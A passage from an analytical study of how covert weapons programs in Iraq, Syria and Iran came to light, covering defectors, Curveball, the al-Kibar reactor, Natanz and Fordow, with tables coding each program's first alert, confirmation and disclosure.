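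Kamel's defection did expose how much Iraq was still concealing. According to the Washington Institute, Baghdad admitted on August 17 that it had made biological weapons. It then described 166 aerial bombs and 25 missile warheads filled with anthrax, botulinum toxin or aflatoxin, a poison produced by mold. The IAEA's *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions 687, 707 and 715* (1995) recounts that Iraqi officials also invited the agency to Baghdad to hear about nuclear work that Kamel had supposedly ordered them to hide. Inspectors then learned the details of the 1990 plan to use the reactor fuel in a bomb. On August 20 Iraqi officials took Ekeus to Kamel's chicken farm and showed him crates holding more than half a million pages of documents, which they said Kamel had hoarded there.

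The Iraqi government disclosed most of this before inspectors had interviewed Kamel, because officials expected him to tell everything and wanted to speak first. Under the rule for confessions under pressure, he gets the credit for these admissions even though other people made them. UNSCOM regarded his departure as a turning point, and its 1999 report to the Security Council divides its disarmament work into the periods before and after he left.

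When Ekeus and two colleagues interviewed Kamel in Amman on August 22, he told them that he had ordered the destruction of Iraq's chemical weapons and that nothing was left of its biological weapons, missiles or nuclear program. The UN did not publish the interview, and these statements became widely known only in early 2003. Politicians who cited Kamel before the invasion mentioned what he had exposed but omitted his account of the destruction, which later proved largely correct. He returned to Iraq in February 1996 after Saddam promised him a pardon, and members of his own clan killed him within days.

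### Coding the two programs

| Program | Start | First alert | Confirmation | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 1981–82 | Suspicious purchases, about 1988–90, from several sources, some unknown; otherwise a supplier's staff, 1988 | Defector, satellites and inspection, May–June 1991 | Forced admission, July 1991 |
| Calutrons only | 1982 | Particles on hostages' clothing, about December 1990; otherwise a defector, May 1991 | Inspection, June 1991, with the defector's and satellites' help | Forced admission, July 1991 |
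| Biological | 1985 | Unknown source, 1990 or earlier | Inspection, spring 1995; otherwise a defector (Kamel), August 1995 | Forced admission, July 1995 |

The nuclear program is in the broad count because of the engineer who fled in May 1991, but the main coding leaves it out of the strict count. It would qualify for the strict count because of the California company's report if nobody had alerted a government earlier and if a firm that Iraq only tried to buy from counts as a supplier. The calutrons have their own line because they were the part of the program that outsiders missed, but they do not count as a separate program. André Gsponer, a Swiss physicist, claims on the Nuclear Weapon Archive site that he discovered in 1979 that Iraq intended to use calutrons. His claim does not change the coding, because he did not write it up until 1995 and no government is known to have acted on it.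 If he was right, however, Jaffar's story that the Osirak bombing drove Iraq to enrichment is at best incomplete.

The biological program is in neither count because UNSCOM had compared Iraq's imports with its needs and forced it to admit to the program before Kamel defected. The broad count would include it if confirmation meant proof of filled weapons. Iraq tried biological work in the 1970s and dropped it, so 1985, when the work resumed, is the better starting date. The first alert came about five years after that, and confirmation came after ten. Inspectors with unusually wide powers were working inside Iraq for four of those ten years. For the nuclear program, the first alert took about seven years and confirmation about nine.

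### Curveball

Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, hours before American and British air strikes, and did not return until November 2002. During those years Western agencies depended on satellites, exiles and intelligence from one another. Hansen notes that George Tenet, the CIA director, acknowledged relying heavily on technical data and other countries' services, and having too few spies of his own.

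The informant known as Curveball, an Iraqi chemical engineer named Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, reached Germany in 1999 and applied for asylum. He told German intelligence that he had helped design germ factories carried on trucks. He said the work took place at Djerf al-Nadaf, near Baghdad, and that an accident there in 1998 had killed twelve people. The Germans passed his account to the Defense Intelligence Agency, which sent out almost 100 reports based on it. In October 2002 American agencies told Congress that Iraq had mobile plants for making germs, and in February 2003 Colin Powell made the same claim to the Security Council.

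The commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, which President Bush appointed to examine the failure, reported in March 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons. It traced nearly all the intelligence on mobile plants to Curveball. Another of the four human sources Powell had mentioned was a former Iraqi major whom the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group, had put in touch with American intelligence. The Defense Intelligence Agency had declared him a fabricator in May 2002, but nobody withdrew his reports, so analysts went on using them. Another source later recanted.

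The commission found no evidence that the Iraqi National Congress had coached Curveball, but the group brought forward other defectors with false stories. In December 2001 one of them, a civil engineer named Adnan Ihsan Saeed al-Haideri, told the *New York Times* that he had renovated secret weapons sites under villas, in wells and beneath a Baghdad hospital. Nobody found weapons at those sites after the invasion. An exile group that wants a government to fall has a motive to select witnesses or embellish their stories, which is another reason to count such groups separately from insiders.

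The Butler Review reached similar conclusions about British sources. After the war, Britain's foreign intelligence service rechecked its main agents in Iraq. It withdrew one agent's reports as unreliable and cast doubt on a sub-source whose information, relayed by another agent, had been important to the assessments. It still trusted two agents, whose reports on Iraqi weapons, the review noted, had been less alarming than the rest. The review also called the German-supplied reports on germ production seriously flawed, and suggested that British assessors had overreacted to having underestimated Iraq before 1991.

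The Iraq Survey Group, a mainly American team that searched the country after the invasion, published its main report in September 2004. It found that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991, had not tried to rebuild its nuclear weapons program after that year, and seemed to have given up its biological weapons work by 1996. It also concluded that two trailers that officials had first presented as mobile germ plants were almost certainly built to make hydrogen for weather balloons. The group's first leader, David Kay, who had led the chase at Fallujah, told the Senate in January 2004 that "we were almost all wrong", and included himself.

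### Checks that would have caught the false reports

Interviewing Curveball would have helped, but German officials kept the Americans away from him until after the invasion, partly because, they said, he spoke no English. An American doctor they allowed to examine him in May 2000 noticed that he spoke excellent English and seemed hung over. When CIA officers finally questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain the contradictions in his account, and the agency withdrew his reporting that May. In 2011 he told *The Guardian* that he had invented the story to bring down Saddam.

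His life story could also have been checked. The Survey Group learned that he had lost his job at Djerf al-Nadaf in 1995 and was abroad at the time of the accident he claimed to have seen. Before the war it would have been dangerous to look for former colleagues in Baghdad, but many Iraqi engineers lived abroad. Satellite photographs showed a wall where he said the trucks drove in and out of a building, but analysts explained it away as a temporary structure or a deception. Inspectors visited the site on February 8, 2003, three days after Powell's speech, and found a solid wall in the trucks' supposed path and no trace of germs.

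Agencies also needed to record where each report originated. Four informants telling the same story provide little confirmation if one is a known fabricator and analysts interpret the others' reports in light of the first informant's. Analysts at the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency did not know who Curveball was, and some assumed that colleagues elsewhere had vetted him. The officer who receives a report can permanently attach a record of its original source, its chain of intermediaries and any later doubts. If the Defense Intelligence Agency had withdrawn the major's reports in 2002, Powell would have lost one of his four witnesses.

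Better vetting of informants would not have corrected the other errors. The main evidence for a revived nuclear program was a set of aluminum tubes that the CIA took for centrifuge parts. Specialists at the Department of Energy correctly thought them better suited to artillery rockets. Analysts also saw more trucks at suspected chemical sites partly because satellites had begun photographing those sites more often. Even the material balance, which had worked well in 1995, misled people. UNSCOM thought Iraq might have made two to four times as much anthrax and botulinum toxin as it declared, and many officials treated the unexplained difference as a hidden stock. Iraqi scientists later told the Survey Group that they had poured anthrax away near one of Saddam's palaces in 1991 and had been afraid to admit it.

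Some people with access did tell the truth. According to the journalist James Risen, in 2002 the CIA persuaded about 30 relatives of Iraqi weapons scientists to ask the scientists about their work, and all reported that the programs had ended. The agency did not pass their reports to policymakers. Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, writes in *The Age of Deception* that his inspectors followed up every intelligence lead they received in the months before the invasion and found nothing. Western officials criticized him for saying so, and doubted him partly because his agency had also found nothing wrong in 1990. But finding nothing in 2003 was much stronger evidence, because inspectors could then enter any building in Iraq without notice, whereas in 1990 they had checked only declared fuel at part of one site.

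## Syria's reactor and chemical weapons

Within three years of the invasion of Iraq, American analysts were again trying to interpret satellite photographs of a suspicious building, this time near al-Kibar, beside the Euphrates in eastern Syria. The building housed an almost finished nuclear reactor, which Israel bombed in September 2007. By contrast, foreign governments had known about Syria's chemical weapons for some thirty years when Syria declared them in 2013, and the declaration then helped to hide what Syria had kept.

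### What Washington knew, year by year

On April 24, 2008, senior American officials explained to reporters how they had identified the reactor. According to the *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), U.S. intelligence agencies had been collecting information since 2001 on contacts between North Korean nuclear organizations and high-level Syrian officials. This information helped them interpret older reports, and they concluded that the cooperation had probably begun in 1997. Construction began in about 2001. In 2002 North Korea was buying equipment for an undisclosed site in Syria and looking for a component of a gas-cooled reactor. By 2003 analysts judged from the people involved that the contacts were probably nuclear, but they did not know what the two countries were doing or where.

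In 2005 the agencies received indications of a joint project in the Deir ez-Zor region. Analysts then searched satellite images of the area and found a large unidentified building near the river. The satellites therefore located the building only after another source had told analysts where to look. The officials refused to discuss that source. One reminded the reporters that American agencies take pictures and listen, which could mean the source was intercepted messages but does not rule out a spy.

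### Why the images were not enough

Analysts can usually recognize a reactor by its large electricity supply, ventilation and cooling systems, but none of these were visible at the building. Syria had added thin outer walls and a light roof to the main hall, which hid an outline much like that of North Korea's plutonium reactor at Yongbyon. The site lay in a canyon, and an earth mound blocked the view from below. Pipes carried river water up the canyon to an underground tank. When analysts went back through older satellite images, the only good ones showed the building already complete on the outside, so they had no clear view of the earlier construction.

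In the spring of 2007 the United States obtained dozens of handheld photographs taken inside and outside the building as work progressed. One showed the steel liner of the reactor vessel before it was installed, covered in small pipes for cooling water. Another showed the top of the reactor, where the tubes for control rods and fuel formed a pattern similar to the one at Yongbyon.

Analysts then checked whether the photographs came from this building. They traced a crawlspace in an interior picture to a wall, a window and a ventilation duct, and found the duct coming out of the same window in the satellite image. Without that match, the handheld photographs could have been taken somewhere else and the building in the satellite images could have been a warehouse. Curveball's story had failed a similar comparison before the Iraq war, but analysts had explained the mismatch away.

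### Where the photographs came from

The American officials said only that they had "acquired" the photographs. The best-known account of their origin is David Makovsky's, published in the *New Yorker* in 2012. As Al Majalla's *Inside Assad's nuclear secrets* (2026) retells it, agents of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, entered the Vienna home of Ibrahim Othman, head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission, in early March 2007 while he was at a meeting of the IAEA's governors. The agents copied material from his computer in less than an hour, and Mossad's chief showed the results to Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, on March 8.

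A book by Michael Bar-Zohar and Nissim Mishal describes another operation, in a London hotel in July 2007, in which agents planted a program on a senior Syrian official's laptop and copied plans and pictures. That date is too late to explain the photographs that Washington had in the spring. The German magazine *Der Spiegel* put a London break-in in late 2006, which would be early enough. The accounts disagree about the city, the date and possibly the victim, but all of them say the evidence came from a computer without its owner's consent. Under the rule that computer intrusion counts as technical intelligence, this evidence did not come from an insider.

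Amos Yadlin, who headed Israeli military intelligence at the time, has since made this less certain. According to Al Majalla, he said in August 2026 that Israel had known very little in 2006 and had obtained images from inside the reactor after "an operation with a Syrian scientist". He could have meant a burglary at a scientist's home or a scientist who cooperated. If the scientist was Othman, cooperation seems unlikely. He publicly denied that the site was nuclear, and he still headed the commission in 2019, seven years after Makovsky's article named him. Syria probably would not have kept him in the post if it had suspected him of spying. But Yadlin may have meant someone else, and intelligence officers have reasons to be vague about their sources.

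Few people were in a position to inform on the reactor project. Al Majalla, drawing on the journalist Ronen Bergman, reports that Mohammed Suleiman, the general who ran it, distrusted electronic communications and sent plans on paper, in wax-sealed envelopes carried by motorcycle couriers. Even senior officers did not know about the project. A former director at Syria's Scientific Studies and Research Centre, the state weapons laboratory, told the broadcaster Al Sharq that staff went to the site for particular tasks and learned nothing outside their own fields. Suleiman's precautions would have failed if a senior official had pictures of the reactor on his computer.

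The coding therefore depends on whether Makovsky's account is accepted. If it is, technical intelligence confirmed the reactor. If not, the source of the photographs is unknown and may have been a recruited agent.

### The bombing and the briefing

Olmert asked President Bush to destroy the reactor. Bush preferred diplomacy backed by the threat of force, and Israeli aircraft bombed the building early on September 6, 2007. Syria had not yet loaded any fuel, but American officials thought the reactor could have begun operating within weeks or months.

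The April 2008 briefing graded the evidence for four conclusions that the agencies had given Bush:

| Conclusion | Confidence at the time of the strike |
|---|---|
| The building was a nuclear reactor | High |
| North Korea and Syria had cooperated on nuclear matters for about a decade | High |
| North Korea was helping to build this reactor | Medium; higher after the strike |
| The reactor was meant to make fuel for nuclear weapons | Low |

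The officials believed all four conclusions. They said "low" described the amount of direct evidence for the last one, which they had reached mainly by elimination. The reactor had no power lines and was poorly suited to research, so they could think of no other use for its plutonium. One of them said earlier experience had taught the agencies to separate evidence from assessment. Bush wrote in his memoir, *Decision Points*, that he could not justify bombing another country unless his agencies were prepared to say it had a weapons program.

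Reporters at the briefing asked where the fuel was, and where Syria would separate the plutonium from it after use. An official replied that there was no reprocessing plant near al-Kibar, and later agreed that the project made no sense without one. One reporter objected that North Korea's reactor followed an old British design that had long been available, so Syria could have copied it without help. The officials answered with evidence of contacts between the two countries, including a photograph taken in Syria of Othman beside the head of Yongbyon's fuel plant, and reports of North Korean nuclear officials in the area in 2007.

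Washington had kept this secret for more than seven months because it feared that public confirmation would push Syria into retaliating against Israel. It had briefed 22 members of Congress but not the IAEA, whose director complained about the delay. Syria used the time to destroy evidence, blowing up what was left of the building on October 10 and burying the remains by the end of the month. The demolition also stripped away the light outer walls and exposed the reinforced concrete around the reactor, and satellite images of the concrete matched the handheld pictures.

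### The IAEA's "very likely"

IAEA inspectors reached the site in June 2008 and collected particles of processed natural uranium, which Syria said came from Israeli munitions. The agency also examined Syria's attempts to buy pumping equipment and large quantities of graphite and barite. Graphite slows the neutrons in this type of reactor, and barite can be added to concrete to block radiation. The IAEA (2010) reported that Syria called the purchases civilian, but that Syria's explanation of the barite conflicted with other information.

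Syria refused to cooperate further after that visit. In May 2011 the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) assessed the destroyed building. The agency's director general, Yukiya Amano, told its governors that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared, according to UN News' *Syria 'very likely' had an unreported nuclear plant, UN agency chief says* (2011). The governors found Syria in breach of its obligations and reported it to the Security Council. The wording was cautious because inspectors arrived after the site had been bombed and cleaned up. They could reach no conclusion about three other locations that seemed to be connected with the site.

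The Carnegie Endowment (2013) noted that when the Syrian civil war began, the International Atomic Energy Agency still had no specific information identifying beyond doubt where the reactor's fuel was. The fuel was suspected to be at Marj as-Sultan, near Damascus, where there was equipment that might have processed fuel, but nobody was known to have seen any there.

### What Syria's new government opened

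Assad allowed some sampling in 2024, shortly before rebels overthrew him that December. The Arms Control Association (2025) reported that samples from one of the three related locations contained many particles of processed uranium, some consistent with converting uranium ore concentrate into oxide. In June 2025 the new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, promised inspectors unrestricted access.

The largest discovery followed a letter Syria sent the IAEA on July 17, 2026, about a site it had never declared. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, visited the site with inspectors in August. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026) says they verified about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. According to Ynet, about 55 tonnes of it was in finished fuel rods. A reactor of Yongbyon's size needs roughly 50 tonnes for a full load,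 so Syria seems to have had enough fuel to start al-Kibar. Inspectors also visited a store holding large quantities of graphite, according to Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026).

Excavation at al-Kibar uncovered a cooling system that the IAEA called consistent with a reactor's. The agency's confidential report of September 1 listed a reactor under construction, a fuel fabrication plant and a fuel store, and linked another location to "planned reprocessing activities". Grossi said the reactor's design was very efficient at producing material for weapons (Liechtenstein, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*, 2026). The following week, the IAEA's board ended Syria's status as a state in breach (Al-Monitor, *IAEA board draws line under past Syrian nuclear activities*, 2026).

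These findings resolve many of the questions reporters asked in 2008 and strengthen the conclusion that American agencies held with low confidence. Al Majalla notes, however, that nobody has shown that Syria ever operated a reprocessing plant or separated plutonium. Satellites, a computer break-in and American and Israeli intelligence had exposed one building, but the fuel plant and most of the uranium remained publicly unidentified for almost two decades.

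Syria's July letter may have been a response to pressure rather than a voluntary declaration. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Israel had been watching a storage site it called "Site 99" for about two years and had bombed the entrances soon after Assad fell. Israeli officials threatened to bomb it again unless someone removed the nuclear material. When American officials raised the matter, the Syrians said they had not known the material was there. Ynet points out that the IAEA's report does not say whether the site in the letter is Site 99. If it is, the credit goes to the source that first revealed the contents to Israel, and nobody has made that source public.

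### The chemical declaration

Egypt is generally thought to have given Syria its first chemical weapons shortly before the two countries attacked Israel in 1973. By September 1983 an American intelligence estimate described Syria's chemical warfare capability as probably the most advanced in the Arab world and named Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union as suppliers. American officials were discussing the program in public by the end of the 1980s. The journalist Joby Warrick writes in *Red Line* (2021) that a chemist in the program spied for the CIA from the late 1980s until his arrest in 2001, after which Syria executed him. He could supply details that satellites could not, but Washington had known of the program for years before he volunteered to spy.

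Syria did not acknowledge its chemical weapons until July 2012, when a Foreign Ministry spokesman said it would use them only against foreign attack. On August 21, 2013, rockets carrying sarin, a nerve agent, killed hundreds of people in the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus. UN inspectors confirmed that sarin had been used, the United States threatened to strike, and Russia proposed that Syria surrender its stockpile. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention within weeks.

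Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, 41 facilities at 23 sites and some 1,230 empty munitions. American and Russian officials had already agreed on an estimate of roughly 1,000 tonnes, so Syria appeared forthcoming. The last of the declared chemicals left the country in June 2014, and contractors finished destroying them in January 2016.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) set up a team in 2014 to check Syria's declaration. Samples the team took from a military research site contained traces of the nerve agents sarin and VX that Syria had not accounted for. Syria also said that it had converted about 2,000 chemical bombs into conventional ones, a claim inspectors could not verify. It amended its declaration repeatedly, and some amendments raised new questions. Of the 26 issues the team opened, 19 were unresolved when Assad fell.

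Lost records and the war could explain some of these gaps, but they cannot explain the sarin that killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible and found that the sarin was probably made with a precursor from Syria's original stockpile. Zaher al-Sakat, a chemical weapons officer who defected in 2013, told a British newspaper that the true stock had been close to 2,000 tonnes, but nobody has verified his figure.

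Syria's declaration concealed its remaining weapons partly by being accurate about what foreign governments could already estimate. It listed more chemicals than they expected, and the visible work of shipping and burning them became the measure of success. Inspectors had a list of sites to visit and needed specific grounds to go elsewhere. Libya had done something similar on a smaller scale, declaring its bulk mustard agent while hiding filled shells. But inspectors can also test a false declaration against other evidence. The OPCW's team found the gaps by comparing Syria's declaration with samples and statements, much as UNSCOM had done with Iraq's growth medium.

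Since March 2025, OPCW inspectors have worked in Syria with the new government's help. The organization said that more than 100 sites, beyond the 26 that Assad's government had declared, might have been part of the program. Its staff have interviewed people who worked on the weapons and collected thousands of documents. *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (Davenport, 2026) reports that by the summer of 2026 the new government was working with the OPCW to dispose of chemical weapons that Assad had stockpiled. Former staff could speak because the government they feared was gone, so their testimony is poor evidence of how many would have come forward while it was in power.

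### Coding the Syrian cases

| Activity | Start | First alert | Confirmation | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor | About 2001 | Unknown source, 2005; otherwise 2003 | Computer intrusion, March 2007; otherwise unknown, possibly a recruited agent | Israeli bombing, September 2007; American briefing, April 2008 |
| Reactor's fuel store only | By 2007 | Unknown source, about 2024, if it is Site 99; otherwise self-declaration, July 2026 | Inspection, August 2026 | August 2026, from press reports and the Syrian government |
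| Chemical program | Early 1970s | Unknown source, 1983 or earlier | Unknown source, 1980s; otherwise a recruited agent, late 1980s | American officials, 1980s |
| Chemical weapons kept after 2013 | 2013 | Inspection, 2014–15 | Inspection after a sarin attack, 2017 | 2015–17, from press reports and investigators |

The fuel store and the retained chemical weapons are listed separately because outsiders found them much later, but they are counted as part of the two programs. The first alert about the reactor came after two to four years, and confirmation came after about six. The chemical program was about ten years old at the time of the 1983 estimate.

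Neither program belongs in the strict count unless the unknown first source was an insider. The reactor belongs in the broad count only if a Syrian scientist chose to hand over the photographs, because without them Washington would not have known what the building was. The chemical program belongs in the broad count if the evidence from the 1980s was too weak to act on before the CIA's chemist supplied his own. The main coding leaves him out because the American estimate of 1983 had already named the suppliers.

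## Iran, from Natanz to the present

Iran has admitted to its enrichment plants, though usually at about the time someone else exposed them, whereas Syria did not account for its reactor until rebels had overthrown Assad. Iran has always denied wanting a bomb. Outsiders learned of its program gradually, over more than 20 years, and nearly every disclosure came from a different kind of source.

In 2003 Iran told the IAEA that it had been developing centrifuges since 1985. It had bought drawings and parts from the Khan network, which later supplied Libya. Iran also had a secret weapon design project, the Amad Plan, which American intelligence agencies believe Iran halted in late 2003. The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, so finding an enrichment plant did not prove that Iran wanted a weapon. The count starts in 1985 because Iran hid the centrifuge work from then on and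 later planned to use it for the Amad Plan.

Western agencies suspected Iran before they could name a site. In the early 1990s they intercepted telexes that an Iranian university had sent to foreign high-technology firms. Analysts took the orders for the first sign of military involvement in Iran's nuclear work, and American assessments reflected that suspicion for a decade, according to Truthout's *Misread Telexes Led Analysts to See Iran Nuclear Arms Programme*. The article argues that the analysts misread the telexes. Even if they did, Iran was buying centrifuge parts from Khan's suppliers in the 1990s, so the agencies' suspicion may have been correct despite the bad evidence.

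### Natanz and Arak

On August 14, 2002, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, the political wing of the Mojahedin-e Khalq, held a press conference in Washington. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the council's spokesman, Alireza Jafarzadeh, described two "top secret" sites under construction at Natanz and Arak, which were hidden behind front companies that bought the equipment. The announcement drew worldwide attention, and the group has claimed credit for the discovery ever since.

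American agencies already knew about Natanz and Arak. Jeffrey Lewis collected the evidence in Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006). In December 2002 the trade journal *NuclearFuel* reported that American analysts had grown more certain over about a year that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. (Heavy water allows a reactor to run on natural uranium, and such reactors are well suited to making plutonium.) The analysts relied partly on reconnaissance photographs and partly on information about Iran's purchases. Around June 2002 Washington gave the IAEA the precise coordinates of the two sites, and a few IAEA staff began studying commercial satellite pictures of them.

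American officials had an interest in saying they had known before the exiles did. George Tenet said in 2004 that it was "flat wrong" to think his agencies had been surprised, and other officials told *Newsweek* much the same in 2005. But the *NuclearFuel* report appeared within months of the press conference, and ElBaradei, who was not an American official, confirmed that his agency had received the information about six months earlier. A speaker from the Institute for Science and International Security, a private research group in Washington, said at the Washington Institute that intelligence agencies had known of some of Iran's secret sites long before August 2002.

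The exile group also wrongly said that Natanz was for producing nuclear fuel, which Lewis takes as a sign that it was passing on second-hand information. The mistake is weaker evidence than he suggests, since a builder or driver at the site could easily have made it too.

Nobody has established who told the group. The group credits its own supporters inside Iran. Shahriar Ahy, an adviser to the son of Iran's last shah, told the *New Yorker* in 2006 that a friendly government had given the information to more than one opposition group. Several writers have named Israel as the source. A government might well use an opposition group to publicize a site without revealing how it found it. Lewis says only that "someone leaked" the information.

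John Negroponte, a former director of national intelligence, seemed to support the group's version when he told an American broadcaster that "sources inside of Iran who are opposed to the regime" had revealed the enrichment work. The group promptly publicized his remark in a press release. Lewis (2007), in *NCRI Still Didn't Discover Natanz*, replied that Negroponte did not take that post until 2005 and that his remark did not change the order of events. Even if the exiles had their own informant at Natanz, American analysts had been suspicious for months before anyone held a press conference. The informant would deserve credit for the first alert only if he or she had reached a government before late 2001, and no public evidence shows that anyone did.

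Urs Tinner, who worked for one of Iran's suppliers, may have contributed to the Americans' information about Iran's purchases. The journalist Ron Suskind wrote in 2006 that they had recruited Tinner in the 1990s, earlier than the date Hansen gives, but either date is early enough for him to have helped. Satellites could show that Iran was digging two enormous pits at Natanz, but a list of the centrifuge parts Iran had ordered would have helped analysts guess what the pits were for.

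The Institute for Science and International Security, a private group, bought commercial satellite images of the site, and CNN first showed them on December 12, 2002. The images were taken while the underground halls were still visible. The institute judged that the site was most likely a gas centrifuge plant and unlikely to be a fuel factory. Corey Hinderstein, one of its analysts, was the first person to say so publicly. According to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, State Department spokesman Richard Boucher said that Iran clearly meant to harden and bury the plant, and that it was "probably never intended to be a declared component" of a peaceful program.

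Iran replied that it had broken no rule. Under its arrangement with the IAEA at the time, a state did not have to describe a new plant until 180 days before bringing in nuclear material, and Natanz had none yet. When ElBaradei visited in February 2003, he found a small pilot plant with centrifuges in place, next to the vast underground halls. The inspectors doubted that any country would build on this scale without first testing its centrifuges with uranium gas, and an undeclared test would have been a breach. Bellona, a Norwegian environmental organization, reported that the IAEA had concluded that Iran had tested some centrifuges at an undisclosed place. An Iranian exile group suggested that the tests took place at a site Tehran described as a watch factory.

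The lead was correct. Iran did not let inspectors take samples at the workshop, which belonged to a firm called Kalaye Electric, until August 2003, after renovating the building. The samples still contained particles of enriched uranium. In October, Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with uranium gas.

### What the exiles got right and wrong

The group's record is therefore mixed. It named three real sites in 2002 and 2003 and helped create the publicity that made Natanz a diplomatic crisis. But it wanted to bring down the Iranian government and had fought on Iraq's side in the Iran–Iraq war. Like the Iraqi exiles who produced false defectors before the 2003 invasion, it had reasons to announce sites whether or not the evidence was good.

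In 2015, while the United States and five other powers were negotiating limits on Iran's enrichment, the group claimed that a company in Tehran was hiding a nuclear plant in its office basement. Defense One's *Today, Everyone's a Nuclear Spy* describes how Lewis and his colleagues refuted this within a week without secret information. The company was real and had employees on LinkedIn, but it specialized in secure documents such as national identity cards.

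Lewis's team first looked at satellite images from the years when the plant was supposedly under construction and saw no building work. They also saw none of the ventilation or electrical substations found at Iran's known enrichment plants. They then built a three-dimensional model and found that the alleged facility was too small for the machinery. The group that alleged the plant existed had published a photograph of a lead door as proof of radioactive material behind it. Lewis found that someone had copied the picture from an Iranian commercial website, and his team noted that none of Iran's known enrichment sites used lead doors, because leaking radiation had never been a concern there.

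The team also used social media and a location app to find someone who had been inside the building. After they checked his identity, he told them that the company regularly brought foreign contractors to the office, which would be unusual if centrifuges were hidden below it.

These checks worked partly because the group had given an address, a date and a photograph, each of which could be compared with independent evidence. An accusation that Iran was hiding an unnamed plant somewhere in the mountains would have been far harder to disprove. The team were also lucky that the claim concerned enrichment, which needs space, power and air, unlike storing weapon designs on a computer.

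### The documents of 2004

In 2004 the United States obtained more than a thousand pages of electronic files in Persian that appeared to come from Iran's weapons project. They described work on a missile's nose cone that seemed meant to hold a nuclear warhead, tests of detonators and explosives, and a small scheme for converting uranium. American officials showed some of the material to the IAEA in July 2005, and newspapers were reporting on a stolen laptop by the end of that year.

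The US government has never named the source of the files. In the best-known account, an Iranian businessman working for German intelligence gathered them, and after the Iranian authorities arrested him, his wife carried them to Turkey and gave them to the Americans. It is unclear whether he had authorized access to the project or got the files from someone who did. In a rival account, which Karsten Voigt, a former German foreign ministry official, says he heard from German officials, the files reached German intelligence through the Mojahedin-e Khalq. That would make their origin even less certain, since the group could have received them from another state.

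Iran calls the documents forgeries. The journalist Gareth Porter, the best-known Western skeptic, has written a book defending that view. His main technical argument is that the drawings show the older nose cone of Iran's Shahab-3 missile, although Iran was already developing a new one, which it flew in August 2004. A forger working from public information would have drawn the old shape, but so would an engineer who had started before the new design existed or whom the missile builders had not told about it. Skeptics also point out that electronic files are easy to alter and that the United States long refused to let the IAEA give Iran copies of many of them, so Iran could not answer them in detail.

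In November 2011 the IAEA explained why it found the material credible overall. The information came from more than ten member states and from the agency's own efforts, and it was consistent about the techniques, the people and the dates. Iran had also confirmed some of the facts, including that certain people and workshops existed and that it had done some work on fast-acting detonators, but denied that any of this concerned nuclear weapons. The consistency is good evidence if the states' sources were independent, which outsiders cannot check.

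The documents were evidence that Iran had wanted a bomb, but they arrived after the project they described had stopped. American analysts learned of the halt only a few years later, when the CIA unexpectedly obtained personal communications among suspected weapons specialists and read them as evidence that the government had ended the work in late 2003. According to Porter, the agency had failed as badly over Iran as over Iraq. The summary of its new estimate, published in December 2007, weakened the case for attacking Iran. Wyn Bowen, Robert Dover and Michael Goodman, British specialists on intelligence, note that America's European allies reportedly thought some weapons work had continued.

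### Fordow

Iran's second enrichment plant was inside a mountain near Qom. By the autumn of 2009 American, British and French intelligence had been watching it secretly, for several years according to American officials. On September 21 Iran sent the IAEA a short letter saying it was building another enrichment plant, without giving a location. On September 25, at a summit in Pittsburgh, Barack Obama, Nicolas Sarkozy and Gordon Brown announced what their agencies had found. IAEA inspectors visited a month later.

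The plant had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, compared with about 50,000 planned at Natanz. American officials argued that it was too small to fuel a power station but large enough to make material for a bomb every year or so. Iran said it wanted a protected reserve in case Natanz was bombed, as it later was.

Bowen and his colleagues write that Iran sent the letter because it had realized that foreign agencies knew about the plant. A senior American official said the same at a briefing in Pittsburgh. A rebuttal published by Common Dreams (2009) cited an unclassified American government question-and-answer document to argue that American intelligence agencies did not know why Iran had written. On this reading, Iran kept quiet in 2007 because it feared an American air attack, and told the IAEA in 2009 because that fear had faded.

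The disagreement has little effect on the coding. Whatever Iran knew, its letter does not count as a self-declaration, because three governments already had strong evidence of the plant and were preparing to use that evidence. The intelligence services therefore get the credit, though it is uncertain where they got their information.

Britain may have had a senior insider. In May 2023 the *New York Times* reported that a British intelligence officer had traveled to Tel Aviv in April 2008 to tell the Israelis that Britain had a spy with high-level access to Iran's nuclear secrets. The newspaper identified the spy as Alireza Akbari, a former deputy defense minister, and reported that Iran had concluded in 2019, with Russian help, that he had revealed Fordow. Iran hanged him in January 2023. Britain has not confirmed that he worked for it, and his family denied the charge. In a recording broadcast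 by the BBC, he said that his interrogators had tortured him into confessing, but the newspaper's account did not depend only on his confession.

If the account is right, Akbari was an unusually well-placed recruited agent, but he may not have given the first alert. Later satellite analysis dates renewed construction at the mountain to 2006, and American officials might have noticed it before he reported it. Even then, his information would have told the agencies what was inside, since many Iranian military sites have a tunnel entrance in a mountain and the entrance alone proves very little.

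### The archive

On the night of January 31, 2018, Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in southern Tehran, cut open safes, and took the archive of the Amad Plan, including tens of thousands of pages and more than 160 discs. Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, presented the archive on television that April, a week before President Trump took the United States out of the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear program. Israel later showed parts of it to foreign specialists, including a Harvard group that wrote the Belfer Center report *The Iran Nuclear Archive*.

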